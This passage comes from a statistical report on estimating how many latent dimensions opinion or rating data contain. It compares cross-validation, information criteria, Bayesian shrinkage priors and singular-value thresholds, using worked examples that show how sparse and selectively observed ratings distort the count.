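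A false axis increases held-out error more in a sparse table, because the fit has fewer ratings to hold positions on that axis near zero. But analysts of sparse data usually penalize large positions, which shrinks a useless axis almost to nothing and makes the error curve flat again. The K with the least error may then be a poor summary, and the whole curve is more informative.

The opposite error arises because cross-validation fits the model on fewer ratings than the analyst has. Suppose a person gives 20 ratings, the statements' positions are known, and a dimension contributes variance 0.055 per cell. With all 20 ratings, estimating the person's position adds an error of about 1/20, or 0.05, so the dimension is just worth including. With five folds, only 16 ratings remain for training and the error rises to 0.0625, so cross-validation rejects the dimension. With twenty folds, 19 ratings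 remain and the error is about 0.053, so cross-validation keeps it. Using more folds reduces this problem but requires more computing.

Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2017) use a much smaller training set in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models*. They tune a penalty on the singular values instead of choosing K directly. If a given share of the table is observed, they train on that same share of the observed cells, so that predicting the hidden cells is about as hard as predicting the missing ones. This is reasonable for their economic data, where most cells may be present. In the running example, it would mean training on 2% of the 20,000 ratings, or 400 ratings for 1,000 people.

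Sparse data also cause a problem when a single rating links two otherwise separate groups of people and items. One of the folds will hold out that rating, and the error on it is then nearly useless for testing K.

### Preferring the smaller number

Many analysts use the one-standard-error rule to avoid choosing too many dimensions. They find the K with the lowest average error and estimate the standard error of that average from the spread between folds. They then choose the smallest K whose average error is less than one standard error above the lowest.

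The rule is easy to apply, but it can be far too strict. In the running example, the squared error on a single rating has a standard deviation of about 1.4, mostly from noise that no model can predict. Averaged over 20,000 ratings, this gives a standard error of about 0.01, so the rule would drop any dimension that lowers the error by less than that. But the noise in each hidden rating is the same for every model, so most of it cancels when we compare the models rating by rating. If the positions were known exactly, a reduction in error of 0.008 would be about six times the standard error of the difference. A cautious rule should therefore be based on the differences between models. Even then, the standard error is only a guide, because the folds share most of their training ratings and so their errors are not independent.

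Li and colleagues reduce the role of chance in another way, by running the whole procedure 20 times and taking the most frequent answer. For networks of 600 members in three groups, with about 15 links per member, this raised the share of correct answers from 73% to 87%. Repetition doesn't help when the procedure is usually wrong, as it was when they made five groups very unequal, with sizes in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. Small groups are easy to miss, and single runs were right 11% of the time, while the most frequent answer was right 6% of the time.

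### Calibrating the training share

Researchers usually choose how much data to hold out by habit. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, propose a way to set the training share from the data. They work with similarity tables, in which each cell records how alike two items are to a group of people, a brain or an AI model. Their model gives every item a non-negative position on each dimension and predicts how similar two items are from the products of their positions.

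They worry that hidden cells may be too easy to predict. Without noise, enough well-placed training cells determine the rest of a low-rank table, as explained in the previous section. Every model with at least the true number of dimensions can then predict the hidden cells perfectly, so the error curve has no unique minimum. Their protocol avoids this by discarding some of the data.

First, the analyst removes cells at random and counts how many of the table's leading components stay stable. The analyst then finds p*, the smallest share of cells that preserves at least 90% of those components' weight, and runs ordinary cross-validation within a random sample of cells. The sample is sized so that each training set contains a share p* of the table's cells, whatever the number of folds. With five folds, the sample is 5/4 of p*, up to a limit of 95% of the cells.

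Across eight data sets, p* ranged from 0.31 to 0.76, and the chosen number of dimensions ranged from 2, for judgements of 92 images, to 268, for associations among 8,647 words. In simulations where the true number of dimensions was known, the protocol came closer to it than two older methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The scree test looks for the point where the components level off, and parallel analysis compares them with components of random data.

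The most informative result comes from 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The protocol chose 35 dimensions, where an earlier model had 66. The 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of unseen choices and the 66 predicted 64.12%, a difference of only 0.15 percentage points. (Guessing would give 33%, and people agree with each other about 68% of the time.) This doesn't prove that 35 is the true number, but it shows that predictive accuracy may only weakly constrain the number of dimensions, even with millions of judgements.

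Much of this may not carry over to ratings. The proof that training cells determine the hidden ones assumes there is no noise. If each rating has its own independent noise, no amount of training data determines a hidden rating, and a model that fits noise still predicts hidden ratings less accurately. The worry is justified for similarities when an analyst computes many of them from the same measurements, because an error in one measurement then affects a whole row. Mahner and colleagues also assume that cells are missing completely at random, and nearly all their tables were complete to begin with. A table with only 2% of its cells observed has no ratings to spare for holding out.

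### What happens under selective observation

All the methods so far test a model on cells that entered the data the same way as the training cells. If people chose what to rate, the held-out ratings are a random sample of what they chose, not of the complete matrix.

We can work out what the procedure then estimates. Let πᵢⱼ be the observation probability of the cell for person i and item j, and let M̂ᵢⱼ be the prediction from a fit that did not use that cell. Suppose for now that people's positions may influence what they rate but the noise, with variance σ², does not. A cell enters the average error only if it is observed, which happens with probability πᵢⱼ, and the folds hide each observed cell exactly once. For large tables, the average held-out error is therefore close to

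Σ πᵢⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ πᵢⱼ + σ²,

where both sums run over all cells, observed or not. To count the predictive dimensions of the complete matrix, we would want the plain average of (Mᵢⱼ − M̂ᵢⱼ)² over all cells instead. The two agree if every πᵢⱼ is the same, or if the errors happen to be unrelated to the observation probabilities. Otherwise cross-validation weights each cell's squared error by its chance of being observed.

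The weighting arises whenever the probabilities are unequal, so it also affects data that are missing at random. But in that case the analyst may be able to work out the probabilities from the records and undo the weighting.

If a dimension adds dᵢⱼ to the rating in each cell and the rest of the model is correct, leaving that dimension out raises the held-out error by Σ πᵢⱼdᵢⱼ² / Σ πᵢⱼ. This increase is small when dᵢⱼ is large only in cells that are rarely observed (small πᵢⱼ), even if the dimension divides people deeply.

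Suppose half the statements on a platform are about the economy and half are about religion, and people mostly avoid the religious ones, so 95% of ratings are of economic statements. Views on religion form a second axis, which adds a variance of 0.30 per cell to the religious statements and nothing to the economic ones. Leaving this axis out raises the mean squared error by 0.15 over the complete matrix, but by only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 over the held-out ratings, a tenth as much. An extra axis confined to economic statements would raise the held-out error by the same amount if it added a variance of only 0.016 per cell to them.

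This can change the chosen number of dimensions, because a second axis also makes predictions for the economic statements slightly worse. Their true positions on that axis are zero, but the fit has to estimate them, and the estimates contain errors. The table gives simple, invented figures for the squared error, including noise of 1.

| | Share of cells | Share of ratings | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
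|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic statements | 50% | 95% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Religious statements | 50% | 5% | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Average over all cells | | | 1.175 | 1.105 |
| Average over held-out ratings | | | 1.0625 | 1.0645 |

Two axes are clearly better over all cells, but one axis is slightly better over the held-out ratings, so cross-validation chooses one and underestimates the number of dimensions. The one-standard-error rule would only strengthen that choice.

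Using more folds doesn't help, because every fold has the same mix of 95% economic and 5% religious ratings. Doubling the number of people and statements doesn't help either if each person still gives, and each statement still gets, as many ratings as before. The analyst then has no more information about any one position, so the errors in the table stay roughly the same. The extra ratings only make the two averages more precise, which makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

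If the same people rated more statements of the same kind, all the estimated positions would become more accurate. Adding the second axis could then eventually improve predictions even on the held-out ratings, though the held-out score would still give the axis only a tenth of its real importance. If nobody ever rates a religious statement, the score gives the axis no weight at any sample size.

The calculation assumed that noise doesn't affect what people rate. If people respond only when their reaction is strong or favourable, the held-out ratings have the same bias as the training ratings. The model with the lowest error then best predicts recorded reactions, but it may not be the one that best recovers M. A held-out test can't reveal this, because the reactions that would contradict the model are missing from both sets.

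Athey and colleagues fit their model with a criterion that treats all observed errors equally, although later periods are more likely to be missing. They suggest weighting the errors by the observation probabilities. With opinion data, one can either reweight the held-out errors, which requires knowing those probabilities, or collect test ratings on randomly assigned items. Without one of these, a held-out comparison of one axis with two, such as the one on Community Notes, applies only to the notes that people tend to rate.

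## Information criteria and Bayesian priors on the number of dimensions

Unlike cross-validation, an information criterion uses every rating to fit the model and then charges the model for its size. For each number of dimensions K, the analyst finds the highest log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the fitted model makes the recorded ratings, and chooses the K with the lowest value of

−2 × log-likelihood + penalty.

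If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the first term is the total squared error plus a constant. An extra dimension can only lower this term, and the criterion favors adding it when the term falls by more than the penalty rises.

### Why AIC and BIC fail

The best-known penalties are those in Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For each parameter, AIC adds 2 and BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations. Both derivations assume that the set of parameters stays fixed while more data make the estimates more precise. A rating matrix violates this assumption because each new person or item adds a position parameter on each dimension. In the running example, with 1,000 people, 1,000 statements and 20,000 ratings, one more dimension adds about 2,000 parameters, which raises the AIC penalty by about 4,000 and the BIC penalty by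 about 19,800.

AIC's penalty for an extra dimension is too small. It assumes that a useless parameter lowers the squared error by about 1, but a useless dimension lowers it by more per parameter because the software can search all possible directions for the one that best fits the noise. In a complete 1,000 × 1,000 table of pure noise with variance 1, the largest singular value is about 63, so the best false dimension lowers the squared error by 63², or about 4,000. That is twice the reduction from 2,000 ordinary useless parameters, and almost exactly equal to AIC's penalty. Even if the analyst knows the noise variance, AIC accepts a false dimension in about one such table in six, and making the square table larger doesn't lower that rate.

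BIC errs the other way when ratings are sparse, favoring too few dimensions. Its penalty for each position is the natural logarithm of the total number of ratings, which is 9.9 for 20,000 ratings. But a person's position depends on that person's 20 or so ratings, which would give a penalty of only 3.0.

BIC can work for ordinary questionnaires if the analyst averages the likelihood over all the positions a person might have. Only the items' parameters are then counted, and with a fixed set of items their number doesn't grow as more people answer. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the candidate models, this version of BIC converges on the right number of dimensions as the number of respondents grows. The theorem covers only complete data and a fixed number of items, so it doesn't apply to a platform such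 as Polis.

### Chen and Li's criterion

In 2002 the econometricians Jushan Bai and Serena Ng published criteria for complete tables in which both the rows and the columns grow in number. Chen and Li extended the idea to tables with gaps. For N people, J items and n observed ratings, they choose the K that minimizes

−2 × log-likelihood + K × max(N, J) × log(n / max(N, J)).

For a complete table with Gaussian noise of variance 1, this has the same form as one of Bai and Ng's criteria. It also works for agree/disagree votes if the likelihood uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum of products into a probability of agreeing. Bai and Ng's criteria don't suit such votes well, because the table of probabilities generally has a higher rank than the table of sums.

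In the running example, n / max(N, J) is 20, so the penalty for each dimension is 1,000 × log 20, or about 2,996. A dimension is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least half the penalty, which is about 0.075 per rating. If every cell were observed, the penalty would rise to 1,000 × log 1,000, or about 6,908, but there would be a million ratings, so a gain of only about 0.0035 per rating would be enough.

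The next table compares the penalties with the gains, all measured in total squared error. The gains from the two real dimensions are calculated as if the analyst knew everyone's exact positions.

| | 2% of cells observed | Every cell observed |
|---|---|---|
| AIC's charge | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| BIC's charge | 19,800 | 27,600 |
| Chen and Li's charge | 2,996 | 6,908 |
| Gain from the first dimension | 6,000 | 300,000 |
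| Gain from the second dimension | 600 | 30,000 |
| Gain from the best false axis | 4,000 or more | 4,000 |

With every cell observed, Chen and Li's penalty for adding a dimension is well above the improvement in fit from noise and well below the improvement from either real dimension, so the criterion selects two. With 2% observed, the penalty is 2,996, which is even lower than AIC's because each person has so few ratings. The second real dimension improves the fit by far less than this, but a false dimension fitted to noise improves it by more. As a rough estimate, the improvement from noise stays near 4,000, because missing cells reduce the noise available to fit and the size of the fitted pattern in the same proportion. The criterion would therefore probably add dimensions that don't exist.

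### What the consistency proof requires

Chen and Li prove that criteria of this kind find the true K with a probability approaching one as the numbers of people and items both grow, provided that the positions stay within fixed bounds and the penalty per dimension lies between two limits. The penalty must grow faster than max(N, J), so that adding a dimension that fits only noise doesn't improve the criterion. It must also grow more slowly than the squared singular value of the weakest real dimension multiplied by the smallest observation probability of any cell. In the running example that product is 0.02 × 30,000, or 600, while max(N, J) is 1,000, so no penalty can satisfy both limits. For the first dimension the product is 6,000, which allows a penalty between 1,000 and 6,000. The theorem concerns large tables, so these comparisons are only a rough guide for the table in the example.

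Uneven observation narrows the range further, because the lower limit grows with the ratio of the highest average observation rate for any person or item to the smallest observation probability of any cell. If some people can never see some statements, that smallest probability is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

For the specific formula above, Chen and Li also assume that no cell's observation probability falls towards zero as the table grows. Large platforms usually violate this assumption. If the numbers of people and statements both double while each person still gives 20 ratings, the logarithm in the penalty stays at 3.0. A false axis still gains about 4 × max(N, J), so growth alone does not stop the criterion from selecting it.

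Chen and Li's simulations, which generated yes/no answers from three dimensions, show the same difficulty. Each setting had 100 artificial tables. With 100 people and 100 items, the criterion chose too many dimensions in about half of the complete tables and in every table with about half the answers missing. With 200 people and 200 items, it was right for every complete table but chose too many dimensions for at least 90 of the 100 tables with half the answers missing. With 300 people and 300 items or more, it always chose three.

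When there were five times as many people as items, the criterion never selected too many dimensions, but it sometimes missed a weak one. In one case with 500 people and 100 items, the third dimension had about a sixth of the others' variance. The criterion missed it in 10 of 100 tables when the data were complete, and in at least 97 of 100 when about half the answers were missing.

The table's shape matters because it changes how much a false axis gains from noise. In a square table, the gain is about four times the number of people, so the logarithm in the penalty must exceed 4, which takes about 55 ratings per person. With five times as many people as items, the gain is only about 2.1 times the number of people, and 8 ratings per person are enough. These figures are idealized, and in the square simulated tables even 100 ratings per person were too few. Chen and Li trace the problem to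 the error bound behind their penalty, which doesn't account for how the number of people compares with the number of items.

In one setting, the chance of a missing answer depended on the person's position on the first dimension, and the results hardly differed from those with purely random gaps. This is a mild test because each person was equally likely to skip any item, so positions affected how many questions people answered but not which ones. It does not cover skipping that depends on the item, such as when someone who hates horror films skips those films in particular.

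### How large should the penalty be?

Chen and Li applied their criterion to a personality questionnaire that the psychologist Hans Eysenck and colleagues had designed to measure extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism. The data came from 824 British women who each answered all 79 yes/no questions, so the criterion added a penalty of 824 × log 79, or about 3,600, for each dimension.

| Dimension added | Fall in −2 × log-likelihood |
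|---|---|
| Second | 5,580 |
| Third | 3,800 |
| Fourth | 2,658 |
| Fifth | 2,413 |

The third dimension improves the fit by more than its penalty and the fourth doesn't, so the criterion selects three. Ordinary penalties on the same likelihood would give very different answers. AIC's penalty would be about 1,800 per dimension, which would select all five dimensions, the most that Chen and Li tried. BIC's would be at least 6,000 per dimension, which would select only one.

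The choice of three dimensions is sensitive to the size of the penalty. A penalty 6% larger would have given two dimensions, and one 27% smaller would have given at least four. The stronger evidence for three is that an earlier analysis by cross-validation also found three, and that people's estimated positions on the three axes closely follow their scores on the questionnaire's own scales, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.88.

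The theory doesn't determine this constant, because multiplying the penalty by any fixed number preserves the guarantee. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice matters, using simulated tables with six true dimensions and 15% or 35% of the cells observed. For each table, they recorded the smallest constant that avoids choosing too many dimensions and the largest that avoids choosing too few. This range widened at both observation rates as the tables grew from 600 × 450 to 2,100 × 1,575. A constant of 0.5, the value in Chen and Li's version, gave the right number of dimensions in most cases once the tables were moderately large.

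This result is encouraging mainly for tables in which the number of ratings per person rises as the table grows. At 15% observed, the average person in these simulations gave about 68 ratings in the smallest tables and 236 in the largest. In the running example, a penalty constant of 0.5 is too small to exclude false dimensions. By the rough figures above, it would have to be at least about 0.67. At 1, the first dimension would still improve the fit by more than its penalty. Any constant small enough to recover the second dimension would also admit dimensions that fit only noise. For a real table of film ratings, Chen and colleagues chose the number of dimensions by cross-validation, which gave eight.

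The constant also depends on the noise variance. Chen and colleagues use squared errors without dividing by that variance, so a constant that suits ratings from one to five stars won't suit ratings from 0 to 100. Chen and Li divide by it and, when it is unknown, suggest estimating it from the largest model considered. That is risky with sparse data. In the running example, a ten-dimensional model has almost as many parameters as there are ratings, so it would leave hardly any error. Without a correction, the estimated noise variance would be close to zero, and every dimension would seem to improve the fit by more than its penalty.

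The criterion also depends on the software finding the highest likelihood for each K. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, warn that finding it is generally intractable, and that when many cells are missing the highest likelihood may belong to a spurious solution. An analyst should at least run the fit from several starting points before trusting a small difference in the criterion between two values of K.

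### Priors that switch off unneeded dimensions

A Bayesian analyst can start with more axes than necessary and use a prior that pulls positions on the unneeded ones towards zero. The estimate is the number of axes on which positions are not pulled close to zero.

Automatic relevance determination is a simple Bayesian prior for limiting the number of dimensions. The items' positions on each axis get a Gaussian prior with mean zero and a separate variance for that axis, which the analyst estimates from the ratings. If an axis explains little, the estimated positions on it are close to zero, so its estimated variance falls. The smaller variance pulls the positions closer to zero in the next round of estimation, and this repeats until the axis has almost no effect.

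This method treats all axes alike, whereas the multiplicative gamma process, which Bhattacharya and Dunson introduced in 2011, makes later axes progressively harder to use. It sets the inverse of each axis's variance to a running product of random factors. If the factors average 2, the inverse variance tends to double from one axis to the next, so positions on later axes tend to be closer to zero.

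*A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations* (Grushanina, 2023) describes two drawbacks of this process. First, the same settings control how fast the unneeded dimensions shrink and how large positions on the real ones can be, so it is hard to get both right. Second, positions never reach exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off below which a dimension no longer counts, and the estimated number of dimensions depends heavily on that choice. In Grushanina's simulations with 100 people, the process typically found about 12 dimensions when there were 50 items and 8 real dimensions. With 150 items and 25 real dimensions, it found 5.

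### The cumulative shrinkage process, step by step

Legramanti, Durante and Dunson (2019), in *Bayesian cumulative shrinkage for infinite factorizations*, proposed a prior that labels each axis active or inactive. Items' positions on an active axis come from a wide distribution, and positions on an inactive axis come from a narrow one centred on zero. The prior probability that axis h is active is

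(α / (1 + α))ʰ.

These probabilities add up to α, so α is the number of dimensions the analyst expects before seeing the data. With α = 5, the first axis is active with probability 0.83, the fifth with probability 0.40 and the tenth with probability 0.16.

A Gibbs sampler fits the model by repeatedly drawing each group of unknowns at random from its distribution given the current values of the others. One round goes as follows.

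1. Draw each item's positions, given the people's positions and the current prior variances.
2. Draw the noise variance of each item.
3. Draw each person's positions, given the items' positions.
4. For each axis, compare how well the wide and narrow distributions account for the items' positions, and draw the label "active" or "inactive" accordingly.
5. Draw new values for the activation probabilities and for the variances of the active axes.
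6. In some rounds, delete surplus inactive axes, or add an axis if too few spare ones remain.

Legramanti and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 rounds and kept every fifth of the next 10,000, leaving 2,000 draws. The number of active axes varies between draws, and the share of draws with three active axes, for example, estimates the posterior probability of three dimensions.

They applied this to answers to 25 personality questions, given on a six-point scale by 126 people over the age of 50. The posterior mean was 2.84 dimensions, with a 95% interval from 2 to 3. On the same answers, the multiplicative gamma process gave a mean of 24.01, nearly one dimension per question, with an interval from 18 to 25. Both fits reproduced the correlations between questions about equally well.

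The intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them is far too narrow. The cumulative shrinkage result is more plausible, since 21 extra dimensions did not improve the fit. But its interval, like the other, excludes five, the number of traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. Grushanina also warns that the sampler for this prior often gets stuck on one number of dimensions. A narrow interval may therefore show only that the sampler rarely moved to other numbers.

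### When the prior decides the answer

Legramanti and colleagues tested the cumulative shrinkage process on simulated data from 100 people, with 5, 10 or 15 true dimensions. The typical estimate matched the true number in all three cases, and changing α from 5 to 2.5 or 10 made no difference. But each simulated dimension contributed as much variance per answer as the noise did, while the second dimension of the running example contributes 3% as much as the noise.

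When dimensions are weak and each person has rated few statements, the prior can strongly affect people's estimated positions on an axis. Suppose that people's positions on the second axis have a prior variance of 1 and that the analyst knows the statements' positions, whose average square is 0.03. Twenty ratings then supply 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 units of information about a person, compared with 1 unit from the prior. The prior therefore has a weight of 1/1.6, or about 63%, in the estimated position. If the person had rated all 1,000 statements, its weight would be about 3%.

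The prior also affects whether the analyst counts the axis as a dimension. Suppose the first axis is certainly active and only one more is possible. The cumulative shrinkage prior then gives odds of α to 2 that the second is active. The table shows the probability of a second dimension for three values of α.

| | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the ratings | 33% | 71% | 83% |
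| Ratings favour a second dimension by 2 to 1 | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| Ratings favour a second dimension by 1,000 to 1 | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.98% |

The three analysts agree when the evidence is strong. When it is weak, one is undecided and another is fairly confident, although both are using the same ratings.

The width of the narrow distribution can matter more than α. Legramanti and colleagues gave it a variance of 0.05. If people's positions have variance 1, statements' positions on the second axis of the running example have a variance of only 0.03. With those settings, the second axis would look much like an inactive dimension even if the analyst knew every position exactly. An analyst who cares about weak dimensions should choose settings that suit the size of those dimensions and report the estimated number of dimensions under several priors.

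### Indian buffet priors for questionnaires

The priors above switch each axis on or off for all items at once. Indian buffet priors do this item by item, so a question about taxes can depend on the economic axis but not the trust axis. The name comes from a story in which items are customers at a buffet and axes are dishes. Each customer takes some dishes that earlier customers took and a few new ones.

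*Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2024) uses an Indian buffet prior for yes/no and graded answers. The prior probability that an item uses axis k averages (α / (1 + α))ᵏ. This is the same formula as in the cumulative shrinkage process, but here α is the expected number of axes per item. *Generalized Cumulative Shrinkage Process Priors with Applications to Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2023) proves that every prior in a broad class that treats all axes alike becomes a cumulative shrinkage prior once the axes are sorted by their probability of being active. The Indian buffet prior is a limiting case of one family in that class.

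Li and colleagues set an upper limit of ten dimensions and search for the most probable set of item parameters. This is faster than sampling, but it estimates the number of dimensions without giving a probability for that number. In a simulation with more items than people, their method found the four real dimensions and left the other six empty.

On real data, the estimated number of dimensions can match an established model even when the dimensions themselves differ. In one survey, 586 people with chronic mental illness answered 35 questions about seven areas of life. The established model has eight dimensions, one for overall quality of life and one for each area. The method also used eight, but it had none for leisure and an extra one for health. In another data set, on brain measurements and psychiatric symptoms, the method used all ten dimensions it was allowed, so the estimate may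 reflect that limit rather than the data.

Li and colleagues also prove a weak upper bound on the estimated number of dimensions. For large tables with more items than people, the estimate is unlikely to exceed a fixed multiple of the total number of links between items and axes. If 350 items each use two axes, that total is 700, so the bound is too loose to be useful when the number of dimensions should be about five.

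### Ten annotators and 3,000 comments

*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) applies its model to value-laden judgements. Ten annotators each read the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration and marked whether each was racist. They disagreed a great deal, with one marking 379 comments as racist and another 1,575. All ten judged the same 5.2% of comments racist and the same 23.8% not racist.

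The model gives each comment a position on one or more scales of racism. Each annotator uses exactly one scale, with their own threshold for calling a comment racist and their own sharpness in applying the scale. A Dirichlet process prior, which sorts annotators into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand, determines the number of scales. The fitted model had two scales, one used by six annotators and the other by four, with a correlation of 0.60 between them. The groups differed most over politically charged comments, where opinion and hostility are hard to separate.

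Under the definition used in this report, the two scales are closer to one value dimension than two. We can split them into their average and half their difference. The average is how racist a comment seems to both groups, which is mostly an item effect. Half the difference is an axis of disagreement, with one group at +1 and the other at −1. If each scale has variance 1, a correlation of 0.60 gives the average a variance of 0.8 and half the difference a variance of 0.2, so most of what the scales measure is shared. The match to one value dimension isn't perfect, because annotators also differ in sharpness.

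Limiting each annotator to one scale could also raise the count. Suppose some annotators react to insults, others to political generalizations, and a third group to both equally. Two ordinary axes can describe all three groups, but under this limit the third group needs its own scale.

Cucco and colleagues found that correlated scales predicted the judgements much better than uncorrelated ones, but they didn't compare two scales with one. Ten annotators with similar backgrounds are also too few to show how many dimensions a wider public's judgements would have. The study's great advantage over platform data is that every annotator judged every comment, so nobody's choice of what to judge could affect the result.

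### When a likelihood can ignore the gaps

In sparse data, the analyst observes both the recorded ratings and the pattern of filled and empty cells. A full likelihood covers both. If the data are missing at random, it splits into two factors:

p(ratings and pattern) = p(recorded ratings | M) × p(pattern | recorded information, ψ),

where ψ stands for whatever governs observation. The second factor doesn't contain M, so it can't favour one number of dimensions over another, and the analyst can drop it. This also requires that ψ and M have no parameters in common and, for a Bayesian, that the prior treats them as independent.

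Chen and Li assume that observation may depend on positions, so the pattern of observed ratings carries information about M, and dropping the second factor discards it. Each recorded rating still follows the model's assumed distribution, so a method that estimates every position separately can still work if each person gives enough ratings.

A Bayesian prior on positions makes such selection more harmful. Suppose people who strongly distrust institutions avoid rating statements about institutions. Few of their ratings then show their position on the trust axis, so the prior pulls their estimated positions towards the average. The missing ratings are evidence that these people are far from average, but a model of the ratings alone can't use that evidence, so it underestimates how much people differ on this axis.

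Both approaches can give wrong answers if the reaction itself affects whether it is observed. In the first section's example, where people record only positive reactions, the estimated average is about 0.8, although the true average is 0. With a flat prior, the posterior centres on 0.8, and its standard deviation falls from 0.1 after 100 ratings to 0.01 after 10,000.

Chen and Li's penalty also doesn't account for which items people rated, because it depends only on the numbers of people, items, ratings and dimensions. On the previous section's platform with economic and religious statements, if 20,000 ratings were evenly spread, the religious axis could lower the squared error by about 3,000, almost exactly the penalty of 2,996. When people avoid the religious statements, the possible reduction falls to 300 while the penalty stays the same.

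Some recent models include the pattern of observation in the likelihood, as Chen and colleagues do, but much of the theory still assumes that observation isn't selective. Huang and Gu, for example, derive confidence intervals for people's positions and for missing cells by assuming that every cell has the same chance of being observed. Intervals and posterior probabilities that depend on such an assumption account for the uncertainty from noise and from having few ratings, but not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

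## Singular-value thresholds for sparse matrices

With a singular-value threshold, the analyst decomposes the table once and counts the singular values that are too large to come from noise. Cross-validation and information criteria instead require a separate model for each number of dimensions. The theory behind the threshold is exact for large complete tables. It also shows how strong a dimension must be to stand out in a sparse table, even when every cell was equally likely to be observed.

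### The noise edge

If a table with n rows and m columns contains only independent noise with variance σ² in every cell, its largest singular value is close to σ(√n + √m), which is called the noise edge. The largest singular value varies little from one large noise table to the next. In the running example, the edge is about 63, and the noise's other 999 singular values lie below it.

In a square table, a real dimension whose singular value in M is θ appears in the noisy table at about

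θ + nσ²/θ,

provided that θ is larger than σ√n, which is about 32 here. The two dimensions of the running example have singular values of 548 and 173, so they appear at about 550 and 179, far above the edge. If θ equals σ√n, the formula gives 2σ√n, which is the edge itself. A dimension weaker than that leaves the largest singular value at the edge. Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, shows that in large tables the positions an analyst would then estimate are unrelated to the real ones.

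For the complete table, the detection threshold is a singular value of 32, which corresponds to a variance of 0.001 per cell. The second dimension has a variance of 0.03 per cell, thirty times the threshold.

### Where to put the threshold

The obvious threshold is just above the edge. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, looked instead for the threshold that recovers M with the least squared error. For a large square table it is

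(4/√3) σ√n ≈ 2.31 σ√n,

or 73 in the running example.

The threshold lies above the edge because it excludes the dimensions that Owen and Wang call harmful. Suppose a dimension has θ just over 32. Leaving it out gives a total squared error of θ², or about 1,000. Including it adds a component with a squared singular value of about 4,000 that is almost unrelated to the real dimension, so the total error rises to about 5,000. The two choices give the same error when θ is about 55, a variance of 0.003 per cell, so the harmful dimensions here are those with a variance between 0.001 and 0.003.

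Even when the true number of dimensions is known, keeping exactly that many doesn't necessarily minimize error. Gavish and Donoho calculate that doing so can produce an error of up to 5nσ² per dimension, compared with up to 3nσ² for their threshold.

Roy and colleagues point out that a threshold can be rewritten as a penalty, so it can be compared with the penalties in the previous section. A threshold of 73 is equivalent to a penalty of 73², or about 5,300, per dimension. For the complete table, that is between AIC's 4,000 and Chen and Li's 6,908.

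If the noise variance is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold at 2.858 times the median singular value. A few real dimensions barely change the median, so it measures the noise. Both constants change if the table isn't square. With five times as many people as items, for example, the constant for known noise variance falls from 2.31 to 1.70, and n is the number of people.

All these constants assume that every cell has the same noise variance. Parallel analysis, a method common in psychology, gets its threshold from the data instead. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) lists the steps:

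1. Subtract each column's average, then shuffle the entries within each column separately.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this, 19 times by default.
4. Count the first dimension if the table's largest singular value exceeds the largest one from every shuffled table. Then compare the second values in the same way, and stop at the first failure.

Shuffling keeps each item's spread of ratings but breaks the link between one person's answers to different items. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that under certain conditions the method reliably selects large dimensions but not smaller ones. One reason is "shadowing", in which variance from the strong dimensions remains in the shuffled table, scattered like noise, and raises the threshold for weak ones. In the complete running example, the threshold rises only from 63 to about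 73. If the first dimension had about seven times the variance of the noise, the threshold would reach 179, too high to detect the second dimension.

### What missing cells do to the edge

Computing singular values requires a complete table. As in the cross-validation of networks, the analyst can put zero in every empty cell and divide every observed rating by p, the share of cells observed. Suppose a cell's systematic rating, measured from the average, is M. In the new table, that cell contains (M + noise)/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is M.

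The cost is extra noise. The expected square of the new entry is (M² + σ²)/p. Subtracting the squared average, M², gives the variance:

(σ² + (1 − p)M²) / p.

The first part is the magnified original noise. The second is present even if the rating contains no noise, because the entry is either zero or a large number. Zheng (2025), in *Estimation of Semiparametric Factor Models with Missing Data*, obtains the same extra term for economic data and finds that estimates become less precise as the share of missing data grows.

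In the running example, the two dimensions together contribute an average squared signal of 0.33. With 2% of the cells observed, the variance per cell is (1 + 0.98 × 0.33)/0.02, or about 66. The noise edge rises from 63 to about 514, while the singular values of the two dimensions stay at 548 and 173. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of observed cells.

| Share observed | Ratings per person | Noise variance per cell | Noise edge | Smallest detectable variance | Real dimensions above the edge |
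|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 63 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 228 | 0.013 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 324 | 0.026 | 2 (the second barely) |
| 2% | 20 | 66 | 514 | 0.066 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 133 | 728 | 0.133 | 1 |

With 2% of cells observed, the first dimension has a singular value of about 669, which is above the edge. The second dimension has a variance of 0.03 and would need 0.066 to exceed the edge, so it is not detected. Sparsity alone reduces the count from two to one, since every cell had the same chance of being observed. At 5%, the second dimension is above the edge in theory, but by less than one unit, which no analyst could tell from chance.

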